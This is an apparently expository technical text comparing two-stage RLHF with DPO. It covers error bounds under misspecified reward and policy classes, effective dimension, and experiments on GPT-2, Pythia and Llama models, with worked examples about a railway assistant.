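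Rollouts also make the gradient noisy, but this noise need not limit the final accuracy. Training scores each answer by $\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x))$ and moves the weights in proportion to the score. At $\pi^*_{\hat r}$, every answer to a prompt has the same score, $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the difference between the scores of any two answers is zero. If training draws two answers per prompt and uses this difference, the noise fades as the policy approaches the optimum, and the $d_P$ weights can converge without a sample large enough to average it out.

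If the policy class does not contain $\pi^*_{\hat r}$, the scores still differ at the best available policy and the noise persists. Training then has to average over more answers or take smaller steps.

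## When the low-dimensional reward model is wrong

The bounds so far assume that the reward class contains the true reward, which is less likely when the class is smaller. Suppose none of the railway's ten scores measures whether an answer suits a passenger who uses a wheelchair. Two answers can then have the same ten scores even though one of them sends the passenger to a station without a lift. The reward model must rate them equally, however many comparisons the staff make. The 1,000 hidden-layer numbers may encode the difference, in which case DPO can learn it.

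### A loss that more comparisons cannot remove

Nika and colleagues measure the mismatch by the largest error of the best linear reward. Their Assumption 6.1 states that some reward $r_{\omega^*}$ in the linear class satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\,\big|r^*(x,y)-r_{\omega^*}(x,y)\big|\le\epsilon_{\text{app}}.$$

If the true rewards of the two wheelchair answers differ by 0.28, $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is at least 0.14, because any single score for both is off by at least 0.14 for one of them.

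Theorem 6.1 gives the bound for two-stage RLHF:

$$G(\hat\pi)\le D(\hat\pi)+\tilde\Theta\left(\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right)+2\epsilon_{\text{app}}.$$

The last term does not depend on $n$. It has a factor of 2 because the gap compares the optimal policy with the learned one, and replacing $r^*$ with $r_{\omega^*}$ changes the value of each by at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$.

Theorem 6.2 covers DPO under the span condition:

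$$G(\tilde\pi)\le D(\tilde\pi)+\Theta\left(\frac{\Lambda_P d_P}{\beta n}\right)+\min\Big\{2\epsilon_{\text{app}},\;O\big(\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear approximation to the optimal regularized policy $\pi^*$. If the divergence between them stays bounded, the extra term shrinks with $\beta$. Nika and colleagues therefore conclude that a wrong reward class leaves two-stage RLHF with an error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can keep improving with more data if $\beta$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, as they assume at the start of their analysis, the divergence is zero and DPO has no extra term.

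### How wrong the reward model can be

At $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's error is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ (leaving aside the difficulties with that choice of $\beta$). If we ignore constants and coverage numbers, the small reward model has the lower bound as long as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+2\epsilon_{\text{app}}<\sqrt{\frac{d_P}{n}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\epsilon_{\text{app}}<\frac{\sqrt{d_P}-\sqrt{d_R}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

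For the railway assistant, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, this allows an $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of up to 0.14 with 10,000 comparisons, but only 0.014 with a million. Solving for $n$ gives the number of comparisons at which DPO catches up.

| Mismatch $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | Comparisons at which DPO catches up |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 81,000 |
| 0.02 | 510,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,000,000 |

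This condition can be too strict for the small model, since $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the worst error on any question. If one question in 50 comes from a wheelchair user and the wrong answer gives a loss of 0.28, the average loss is at most 0.006, provided the omission does not distort the fit on other questions.

The condition also uses slow rates. At a fixed $\beta$, the regularized gap depends on the variance of the reward error, and an error between $-\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ has a variance of at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}^2$. A policy that is optimal for $r_{\omega^*}$ therefore has a regularized gap of at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}^2/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, a mismatch of 0.05 costs no more than 0.0125, compared with 0.1 under Theorem 6.1. Combining this with the fast rates for both methods moves the break-even point to

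$$\epsilon_{\text{app}}=\sqrt{\frac{2(d_P-d_R)}{n}},$$

which is 0.044 at a million comparisons, about three times what the slow rates allow.

The condition is too generous in another respect, because the constant $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ relies on the fitted weights approaching $\omega^*$ as the data grow. Maximum likelihood instead finds the weights that best predict the pairs people compared, and when the reward class is wrong, those weights can work poorly for other answers.

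Suppose one score counts the relevant details in an answer, from 0 for none to 1 for ten, and another records whether the fare is correct. The first detail is worth 0.1 to passengers, ten details together are worth 0.4, and a correct fare is worth 0.6. A linear reward with weights 0.4 and 0.6 is exact except for answers with a single detail, where it is off by 0.06, so $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is at most 0.06. But the staff only compare an answer that has no details and a wrong fare with answers that add one detail or correct the fare. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted weight on details is 1.0, so the reward model scores an answer with ten details and a wrong fare higher than one with no details and a correct fare. At a small $\beta$ the assistant loses 0.2, which is more than $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}=0.12$.

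The theorem holds if its bound includes a coverage factor, $\Lambda_R$. When the reward class does not contain the true reward, the gradient of the loss at $\omega^*$ does not average to zero, which can shift the fitted weights by about $2.5\,\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ in the data norm. The permanent term in the bound then becomes about $(2+5\Lambda_R)\,\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the errors of the fitted reward rather than those of the best reward in the class. If the policy class can represent every reward in the reward class, the regularized gap is at most the largest difference between the fitted reward's errors on two responses. This difference is 0.6 in the fare example, so their bound holds there.

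A company that finds its ten scores inadequate can add an eleventh for step-free access instead of switching to DPO. This removes that mismatch and raises $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ only from 0.032 to 0.033 at 10,000 comparisons. If the engineers do not know what is missing, they can add some of the hidden-layer numbers to the reward model. Each addition may reduce $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ but leaves more weights to estimate.

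### When the policy class is too small

The policy class can also be too small, for instance when a company can afford to train only part of a network. Shi and colleagues compare the methods assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimization, so only the limits of the reward and policy classes affect the results.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
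|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it, and two-stage RLHF may not |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may not | Either method can win |

When the reward class contains the true reward, unlimited comparisons determine it up to a constant for each prompt. The second stage then finds the available policy with the highest regularized value. DPO instead chooses the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons. If some policy predicts them perfectly, that policy is also optimal. Otherwise, the policy that predicts best may not have the highest value.

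Proposition 3 proves this with three responses. The first two have a true reward of 1 and the third has 0. The reference policy chooses all three equally often. The third response's policy features are the average of the first two's, so its implicit reward must be halfway between theirs.

DPO can't raise the first response above the third without pushing the second below it. The comparisons favor the first two responses equally, so their effects on the policy cancel and DPO returns the reference policy for any $\beta$. Two-stage RLHF learns a reward that rates the first two responses equally good, and its policy can favor either one. At $\beta=0.1$, it almost always picks the same good response and reaches a regularized value of 0.890, while DPO stays at 0.667. An unrestricted policy would reach 0.959. Once the penalty weight $\beta$ exceeds about 1/3, two-stage RLHF also stays at the reference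 policy and loses its advantage.

The proof of Proposition 5 reverses the restrictions. The policy can be any distribution, but the third response's fitted reward must lie halfway between the other two. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so two-stage RLHF returns the reference policy. That policy has a value of 0.667, while DPO reaches 0.959.

The first example also shows a limit of Theorem 6.2. If the reward model uses the same features as the restricted policy, the span condition holds and $\epsilon_{\text{app}}=0.5$. The best policy in the class has a divergence of about $\log 2$ from $\pi^*$, so the theorem's extra term should be of order $\beta\log2$ and vanish as $\beta$ goes to zero. But DPO's loss is 0.29 at $\beta=0.1$ and approaches 1/3 as $\beta$ goes to zero. Reducing $\beta$ improves the best policy in the class, but DPO still does not learn that policy.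 DPO therefore avoids the error from a wrong reward class only if its policy class is large enough, and a larger class usually requires more labels.

### Why the choice of comparisons matters

Gopalan and colleagues give a geometric description of DPO's error. If we list the reward of every response to every prompt, each reward function becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are prompt–response pairs. The implicit rewards that a policy class can express form a surface in that space. Their Proposition 1 shows that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the point $r$ on this surface that minimizes

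$$\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times people compare $y$ with $y'$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between two win probabilities. If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. If it lies off the surface, the counts decide which errors DPO avoids.

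Their example shows how large the effect can be. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and the single policy feature takes the values 1, −1 and 0. Two-stage RLHF is given the true reward, and both methods use $\beta=1$.

| Method and comparisons | Probability of the best response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare responses 1 and 3 | 9% | 1.85 |
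| DPO, nearly all pairs compare responses 1 and 2 | 51% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 67% | 2.42 |

In the second row, people correctly prefer response 1 to response 3. The policy has only one weight, and it can favor response 1 over response 3 only by increasing that weight, which also lowers the probability of response 2, the best one. DPO ends up with a lower expected reward than the reference policy, even with unlimited data and a reference policy that chooses every response equally often. Two-stage RLHF would have the same problem if its reward model had only this one feature.

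The local analysis of Gopalan and colleagues explains when the two methods should part. If $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to $\mu$, and for log-linear policies the solution of two-stage RLHF is approximately

$$\hat\theta\approx\theta_\mu+\frac1\beta\,H_\mu^\dagger\,\text{Cov}_\mu(\psi,r^*),$$

where $H_\mu$ is the covariance of the policy features under the reference policy, averaged over prompts, and $\text{Cov}_\mu(\psi,r^*)$ is their covariance with the true reward. This is a least-squares regression of the true reward on the policy features, and it weights each response by how often $\mu$ produces it. Any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with the features has no effect.

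When reward differences are small, DPO is also approximately a least-squares regression, but its weights come from the compared pairs. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$, the two regressions have the same solution. A small policy class is therefore much less harmful to DPO when $\beta$ is large and the comparisons are representative. As $\beta$ falls, two-stage RLHF gives more weight to the responses that its new policy produces, while DPO's weights still depend on the original pairs.

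Gopalan and colleagues use this analysis to design AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds a free offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A constraint limits the offsets to the part of the reward that has no effect on two-stage RLHF's solution. The offsets can then account for preferences that the policy cannot represent, so those preferences no longer distort the policy's weights. The researchers prove that AuxDPO finds approximately the same policy as two-stage RLHF when $\beta$ is large and data is unlimited.

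The finite-sample version has weaker theoretical support. With $n$ comparisons there are $2n$ offsets and $d_P$ constraints, one for each policy parameter. For a large network, $d_P$ is far larger than $n$. If the gradients for the $2n$ responses are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the constraints exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the exact constraints with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets away from zero, so the proof does not directly explain the implementation's results.

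### When both classes are wrong

If neither the reward class nor the policy class contains its target, the methods still perform equally well when the two classes match. When the classes differ, Shi and colleagues find that neither method is better in general, and comparing the classes' sizes isn't enough to determine which will do better.

The example for a smaller reward class reuses the three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and allows only one reward model, which wrongly rates the first response above the second. This error helps two-stage RLHF because it breaks the tie that keeps DPO at the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$, two-stage RLHF reaches a value of 0.729, while DPO stays at 0.667 (Proposition 8). With a different policy class that includes nearly every distribution except the optimum, DPO does better.

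When the reward class is larger, Proposition 9 also gives one example that favors two-stage RLHF and one that favors DPO. In the example that favors DPO, the best available reward model exaggerates the true differences, and two-stage RLHF moves too far from the reference policy. The loss is only about 0.000005, so the example proves that a larger reward class can hurt, but not that the harm is large enough to notice.

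Collecting new comparisons during training, as online DPO does, sometimes helps. In Proposition 7, the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and the policy class limits how strongly the policy can favor one response. The reward class matches the policy class, so ordinary DPO and two-stage RLHF return the same policy, with a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches about 20.3. New comparisons gradually shift the weight towards the responses that the policy favors.

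Sampling schemes that compensate for the flat parts of the sigmoid don't always help. In Proposition 4, where the rewards are 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at the reference policy even with such a scheme. Its value is 8.0, against 9.9 for two-stage RLHF with the true reward. Sampling cannot break the tie between the first two responses, because the comparisons still favor them equally.

### Tests with weakened language models

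Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 question–answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and harmful answers. They used a separate reward model, already trained to score harmlessness, as the true reward. They then trained on 10,000 prompts and evaluated on another 2,000.

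In the strong-reward condition, two-stage RLHF used the true reward. In the weak-reward condition, it used a reward model made from the fine-tuned GPT-2, with only the last block of layers and a new linear output trainable. All of the strong policy's weights were trainable, while the weak policy had the first half of its blocks frozen.

| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Two-stage RLHF, with a clear lead as rewards grew larger |
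| Strong | Weak | Two-stage RLHF |
| Weak | Strong | Online DPO |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO |

Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4 for the first row, and by 1 in the other tests. They attribute the result in the last row to a reward model that was even more limited than the policy.

These results agree with the propositions, but the tests compare somewhat different methods. All four tests used online DPO, which received exact preference probabilities for its outputs, computed from the true reward, throughout training. In the weak-reward tests, two-stage RLHF had only a reward model fitted beforehand to a fixed dataset. Online DPO may have won those tests partly because it had better feedback, and not only because the reward model was limited. A company using ordinary DPO would not have that feedback.

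The strong-reward tests are fairer because both methods could use the true reward to evaluate new outputs. For stability, the second stage of RLHF replaced the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm with a regression that fitted differences in implicit reward directly to differences in true reward, whereas online DPO fitted preference probabilities. RLHF's lead with a weak policy therefore came from a different training objective and did not involve learning a reward from labels. Some of the lead may also have come from easier optimization, because two-stage RLHF did better at high reward scales even when the policy was strong and both methods should have had the same optimum.

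Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, this model correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training on preferences made from other MMLU-Pro questions raised its accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Training on a general preference dataset instead raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

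They also varied the number of trainable parameters in smaller models, from the whole network down to the last block or a small adapter inside it, with 20 seeds per setting. Accuracy generally rose as they trained more of the network, but training more than 75% of it helped little. AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO in the most restricted settings, as expected if a small policy class distorts DPO. None of these experiments included two-stage RLHF, so they do not show how much of the remaining error a separate reward model would remove.

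## Evidence on whether rewards are simpler than policies

Two-stage RLHF saves labels only if the reward has a lower effective dimension than the policy. This was an assumption in the railway example, which had ten scores and 1,000 hidden-layer numbers. For real language models it has to be tested, and the evidence so far is mostly indirect.

### Why parameter counts do not settle the question

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare two reward models that share a network. The network turns a text into $D$ hidden numbers. An explicit reward model multiplies them by $D$ weights to get one score, while a language model has $D$ weights for every token in its vocabulary. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 hidden numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If engineers freeze the shared network and train only the last layer, the reward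 model has 2,048 trainable weights and the policy has 263 million, about 128,000 times as many. If they train everything, each has about 1.2 billion.

Neither ratio predicts how many labels the methods need, because labels can determine only the directions that vary in the data. The proof of the reward bound contains a better count than $d_R$. The noise in that proof was at most proportional to

$$d_\lambda=\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_R\big)=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda},$$

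where $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_R$. The proof then replaced this sum with $d_R$, the largest value it can have. A direction counts as almost 1 if the compared answers vary a lot along it and as almost 0 if they hardly vary. Suppose $s_j=1/j^2$ and $\lambda=1/10{,}000$. Then 1,000 features have an effective dimension of 147, and a million features have an effective dimension of 157.

The task also matters, because an estimator that favors rewards with few features needs fewer labels when the true reward is of that kind. Neural networks may favor such rewards without an explicit constraint. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that gradient training tends towards simple functions and that a larger network often needs no more data than a small one. Effective dimension therefore has to be measured experimentally, by checking which features a trained model uses or how fast its error falls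 as labels are added.

### How many features a reward uses

Yao and colleagues, who derived the sparse rates used in the two-token task, froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained a linear reward on its 2,048-dimensional hidden state. They added an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets the less useful weights to zero. The table shows how many weights remained nonzero on two preference datasets, rm-static and SHP. The last column is the reported share multiplied by 2,048.

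| Dataset | Comparisons | Share of weights kept | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 800 | 4.5% | 92 |
| rm-static | 3,200 | 7.5% | 154 |
| SHP | 800 | 4.2% | 86 |
| SHP | 3,200 | 7.2% | 147 |

The penalty also raised test accuracy by at least 3%, so the discarded weights were lowering accuracy overall at these sample sizes. Shi and colleagues cite the percentages as evidence that real rewards are sparse.

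The percentages do not identify a fixed number of features that people care about, because the penalty shrinks as the data grows. Yao and colleagues set it to $0.5/\sqrt n$, so it halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, and some weights that it removes at 800 comparisons remain at 3,200. If the number of remaining weights kept growing at the same rate, a model fitted to the full rm-static dataset of 76,300 comparisons would have about 500, a quarter of the total. This extrapolates a long way from two points, but it suggests a reward with a few large weights and many smaller ones.

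The gain in accuracy is also weaker evidence for sparsity than it seems. With 2,048 weights and at most 3,200 comparisons, a linear model can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so the unpenalized reward was bound to overfit. A penalty that shrinks every weight without setting any to zero might have helped as much. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network and penalized only the last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

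Sparsity also depends on the coordinates. A reward that uses only one direction in the hidden space can still have 2,048 nonzero weights if that direction does not align with a single coordinate. Shi and colleagues mention low-rank structure as another form of simplicity, which an $\ell_1$ penalty might not find.

Even at face value, these counts imply a modest saving. In the two-token task of Shi and colleagues, the sparse reward has an error of order $k\log d/n$ and the dense policy has an error of order $d/n$. With $d=2{,}048$, $k\log d$ is about 700 for 92 weights and 1,170 for 154, so the reward model would need between a third and just over half as many comparisons as DPO. Under the sharper minimax rate that Yao and colleagues prove, $k\log(d/k)/n$, it would need about a seventh to a fifth as many. Both estimates assume a policy with 2,048 equally important weights, but Yao and colleagues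 did not measure a policy.

### Explicit and implicit rewards on small datasets

Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. They drew training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, using one set of labels for which answer was better overall and another for which was safer. On each training set, they trained one copy of the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large as an explicit reward model and another with DPO. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data, so underfitting is unlikely to explain the difference.

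The explicit reward did better as the number of comparisons fell, on both kinds of label. The two networks are almost the same size, so their nominal dimensions cannot explain this. A lower effective dimension for the reward could explain it, because the gap between $d_P/n$ and $d_R/n$ grows as $n$ shrinks.

Shi and colleagues present the experiment as support for their sparsity theorem, but the experiment is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be of order $d^2$, whereas these runs have at most 9,000 comparisons for 774 million parameters. The reward model also had no sparsity constraint, and without one the theorem gives both methods the same rate. If sparsity produced the advantage, ordinary training must have found the sparse solution without that constraint.

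### Making the policy simpler or the reward more complicated

Swamy and colleagues tried to change the relative complexity of the reward and the policy. Their main task is summarizing Reddit posts, for which they use 92,900 human comparisons and Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the two-stage method, a reward model fitted to the comparisons ranks 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy trains on the best and the worst. Both methods train the policy with the DPO loss, so a better optimizer can't explain any difference in their results. GPT-4o judges the summaries on 600 test posts.

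Two-stage training consistently performed better on this task. The researchers then tested their prediction that the advantage disappears when judging an answer is as complicated as writing it.

The first test simplified the policy by limiting summaries to two words. Generating only a couple of tokens requires little planning, so the policy's soft values should be hardly more complicated than the reward. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training summaries, and the researchers used 6,000 test posts to detect small differences. Two-stage training improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point.

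The second test made the reward more complicated by using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. To compute this score, a reward model would need the reference summary for every post, and a policy with the same information could copy it out. Two-stage training brought no improvement, but another round of ordinary DPO brought a small one, so DPO had not already reached the best possible score.

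Both results agree with the prediction, though each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model cannot infer a new post's reference summary from the post alone, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. Neither test measured how complicated the reward or the policy was.

Swamy and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model. They generated several summaries per post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of equal size, and a larger one brought no clear benefit. They take this as evidence that judging summaries is easy. The result shows that 1.4 billion parameters are enough for the reward, but not that the policy needs more effective dimensions. Extra parameters would also fail to help with a complicated reward if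 the labels limited accuracy.

The most direct test of the error rates varied the number of human comparisons, $n$. The gap in win rate stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. If the two effective dimensions were fixed and both errors fell as $1/\sqrt n$, the difference between the errors should halve each time the dataset quadruples. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model may learn a more complicated function as data accumulate, which would preserve the gap until the data determine the whole policy.

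The weight counts of Yao and colleagues grow in this way, roughly as $n^{0.37}$, but too slowly to keep the gap constant. If both effective dimensions grew at that rate, the gap would still shrink by about a third each time $n$ quadrupled. This calculation is rough because win rates are not proportional to lost reward, but a constant gap suggests a cause that more labels do not remove, at least at these sample sizes.

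A shortage of prompts does not seem to be the cause. When Swamy and colleagues added the prompts from their supervised training set to the second stage, using only the reward model for labels, the win rate barely changed.

They also compared the accuracy of three kinds of reward on held-out human comparisons. An explicit reward model did best, a reward made from the policy's log-probabilities alone came second, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities, came last. Dimension might explain why the explicit model did better than the log-probability reward, but so might its training settings, since it used ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two. Dimension does not explain why DPO's implicit reward did worse than the log-probability reward, because the reference policy is fixed and adds no weights to estimate.

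### A rival explanation: reliance on particular words

Razin and colleagues agree that implicit rewards usually rank answers less accurately, but they dispute that this is because good answers are hard to generate. Suppose correct answers have reward $\delta$ and wrong ones have 0. They prove (Theorem 1) that an implicit reward can perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones even if the policy's chance of giving a correct answer is at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ times the reference policy's. With $\delta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is 7.4, so if the reference policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly, the policy's chance is still below one in a hundred million.

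They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every graph. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in new graphs with 99.3% accuracy as an implicit reward model and 98.0% as an explicit one. When the same implicit model was used as a policy, it produced no correct routes.

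The result shows that an accurate reward does not guarantee a good policy. It does not show that DPO produces a worse policy than two-stage RLHF, because the optimal regularized policy is subject to the same limit of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. Two-stage RLHF with the same reward, reference policy and $\beta$ would therefore also rarely find a route. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain why policies trained by the two methods differ.

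Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular tokens in the training answers. In the simplest case, answers are one token long and the network is frozen. Suppose passengers always prefer "yes" to "no". Training with DPO on their comparisons changes only the weights for "yes" and "no", since the normalizer cancels, so it can never make the implicit reward higher for "sure" than for "never". An explicit reward model uses one set of weights for all answers, so it also ranks the new pair correctly if the hidden numbers for "sure" resemble those for "yes". Theorem 2 proves that the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens in this setting.

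The rival explanation is a special case of the dimension argument in this case. The policy has a separate block of weights for each token, so comparisons of some tokens don't test the blocks for the others, which is poor coverage in the theory's terms.

With longer answers the effect can be worse than ignorance. After one training step, the change in the implicit reward of a new answer is a sum over pairs of tokens, where $a$ comes from the new answer and $b$ from a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts, $c_a$ and $c_b$, by

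$$\mathbb 1[a=b]-\pi(a\mid c_b)-\pi(b\mid c_a)+\sum_v\pi(v\mid c_a)\,\pi(v\mid c_b).$$

If "agree" and "concur" each have probability 0.5 in both contexts, the coefficient is 0.5 when the tokens match and −0.5 when they differ. Rewarding an answer that uses "agree" can therefore lower the reward of an answer that uses "concur".

Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and marked the agreeing ones as preferred. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit rewards remained perfect, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2% accuracy. Random errors from having too many weights would push accuracy towards 50%. Dimension alone does not explain why the implicit reward systematically ranked the wrong answer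 higher.

They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a chat dataset (UltraFeedback) and a mathematics dataset (RewardMATH). The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
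| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The largest difference is on the second mathematics dataset, although both kinds of reward did equally well on the first. The order reverses when models trained on chat judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not determine the cause of this reversal. The explicit model may have learned a simple reward that suits chat but omits something that matters in mathematics.

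### Which results dimension explains

Shi and colleagues cite the accuracies reported by Razin and colleagues to support their own claim that DPO learns rewards less efficiently. The accuracies on familiar chat answers support this claim, but several other results do not follow from a difference in dimension.

| Result | Simpler reward | Reliance on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rewards do better with few comparisons | Fits | Fits |
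| No clear two-stage gain on two-word summaries | Fits | Does not clearly fit |
| No two-stage gain under ROUGE-L | Fits | Fits |
| Constant gap as comparisons increase | Fits only if effective dimensions grow quickly | Unclear |
| Implicit rewards check routes accurately | Fits only if data are plentiful | Fits |
| Implicit rewards reverse the order of paraphrases | Does not fit | Fits |
| Implicit rewards do better in new subject areas | Does not fit | Not predicted |

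The two-word test is the best evidence for the argument from dimension. If reliance on tokens explained the two-stage advantage, the advantage should persist for very short answers, since Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues concerns single-token answers, but it nearly disappeared. The ROUGE-L test does not distinguish the two explanations, because a reward that depends on exact words suits a score that counts exact words. The routes test is consistent with the token explanation, because every answer lists the same points in a different order, so the test answers contain no unfamiliar tokens.

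### An experiment that would test the predicted ratio

None of the experiments above varies $d_R$ and $d_P$ independently and measures the resulting error. A simulation could do this. It would generate random policy features for a fixed set of prompts and answers, use $d_R$ of them as the reward features, and draw the true reward's weights at random. This guarantees the span condition. Both methods are quick to compute with a uniform reference policy and simulated Bradley–Terry labels.

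One series of runs would hold $d_R$ at 10 and raise $d_P$ from 10 to 1,000, and another would hold $d_P$ at 1,000 and raise $d_R$. When the dimensions are equal, the two methods should return the same policy. A third method, DPO restricted to the reward features, should match two-stage RLHF throughout. If it did not, something other than the number of weights would be affecting the error.

The choice of error measure decides whether $\sqrt{d_P/d_R}$ is the right prediction. Suppose each prompt has two answers whose true rewards differ by $\Delta$, and the fitted difference has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s\approx2\sqrt{d/n}$. A policy that always picks the answer with the higher fitted reward has an expected loss of

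$$\Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The largest value over all $\Delta$ is about $0.17s$, which is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the reward differences are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $s$ is small, the average loss is $s^2/4$, or $d/n$.

For the railway assistant with a million comparisons, the largest losses are 0.0011 for two-stage RLHF and 0.011 for DPO, a ratio of $\sqrt{d_P/d_R}=10$. The average losses are 0.00001 and 0.001, a ratio of $d_P/d_R=100$. A simulation with randomly chosen rewards could therefore produce a ratio of 100 without contradicting the theory. To test the square-root ratio, a researcher has to search for the hardest reward difference separately for each method and sample size.

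The number of comparisons each method needs to reach the same error is a more robust measure. If the error is proportional to a fixed power of $d/n$, DPO needs $d_P/d_R$ times as many comparisons, whatever the power.

The same measure works for language models whose effective dimensions are unknown. If DPO needs 5,000 comparisons to rank answers as accurately as an explicit reward does with 1,000, and 50,000 to match it at 10,000, the ratio of effective dimensions is about 5. If the ratio changes with the sample size, the dimensions may grow with the data, or the gap may have a different cause. Shi and colleagues used 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons in their experiment, which could reveal a ratio of up to 9. Detecting the railway's ratio of 100 would require the largest sample to be at least 100 times the smallest.

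To test whether DPO's disadvantage comes from effective dimension or from reliance on particular tokens, researchers could repeat the measurement on paraphrased test answers. They could also add paraphrases of each training answer with the same label, counting each group as one human comparison. If the disadvantage then disappeared, dependence on wording would be the better explanation. If DPO still needed the same multiple of comparisons, the result would favor a difference in effective dimension.
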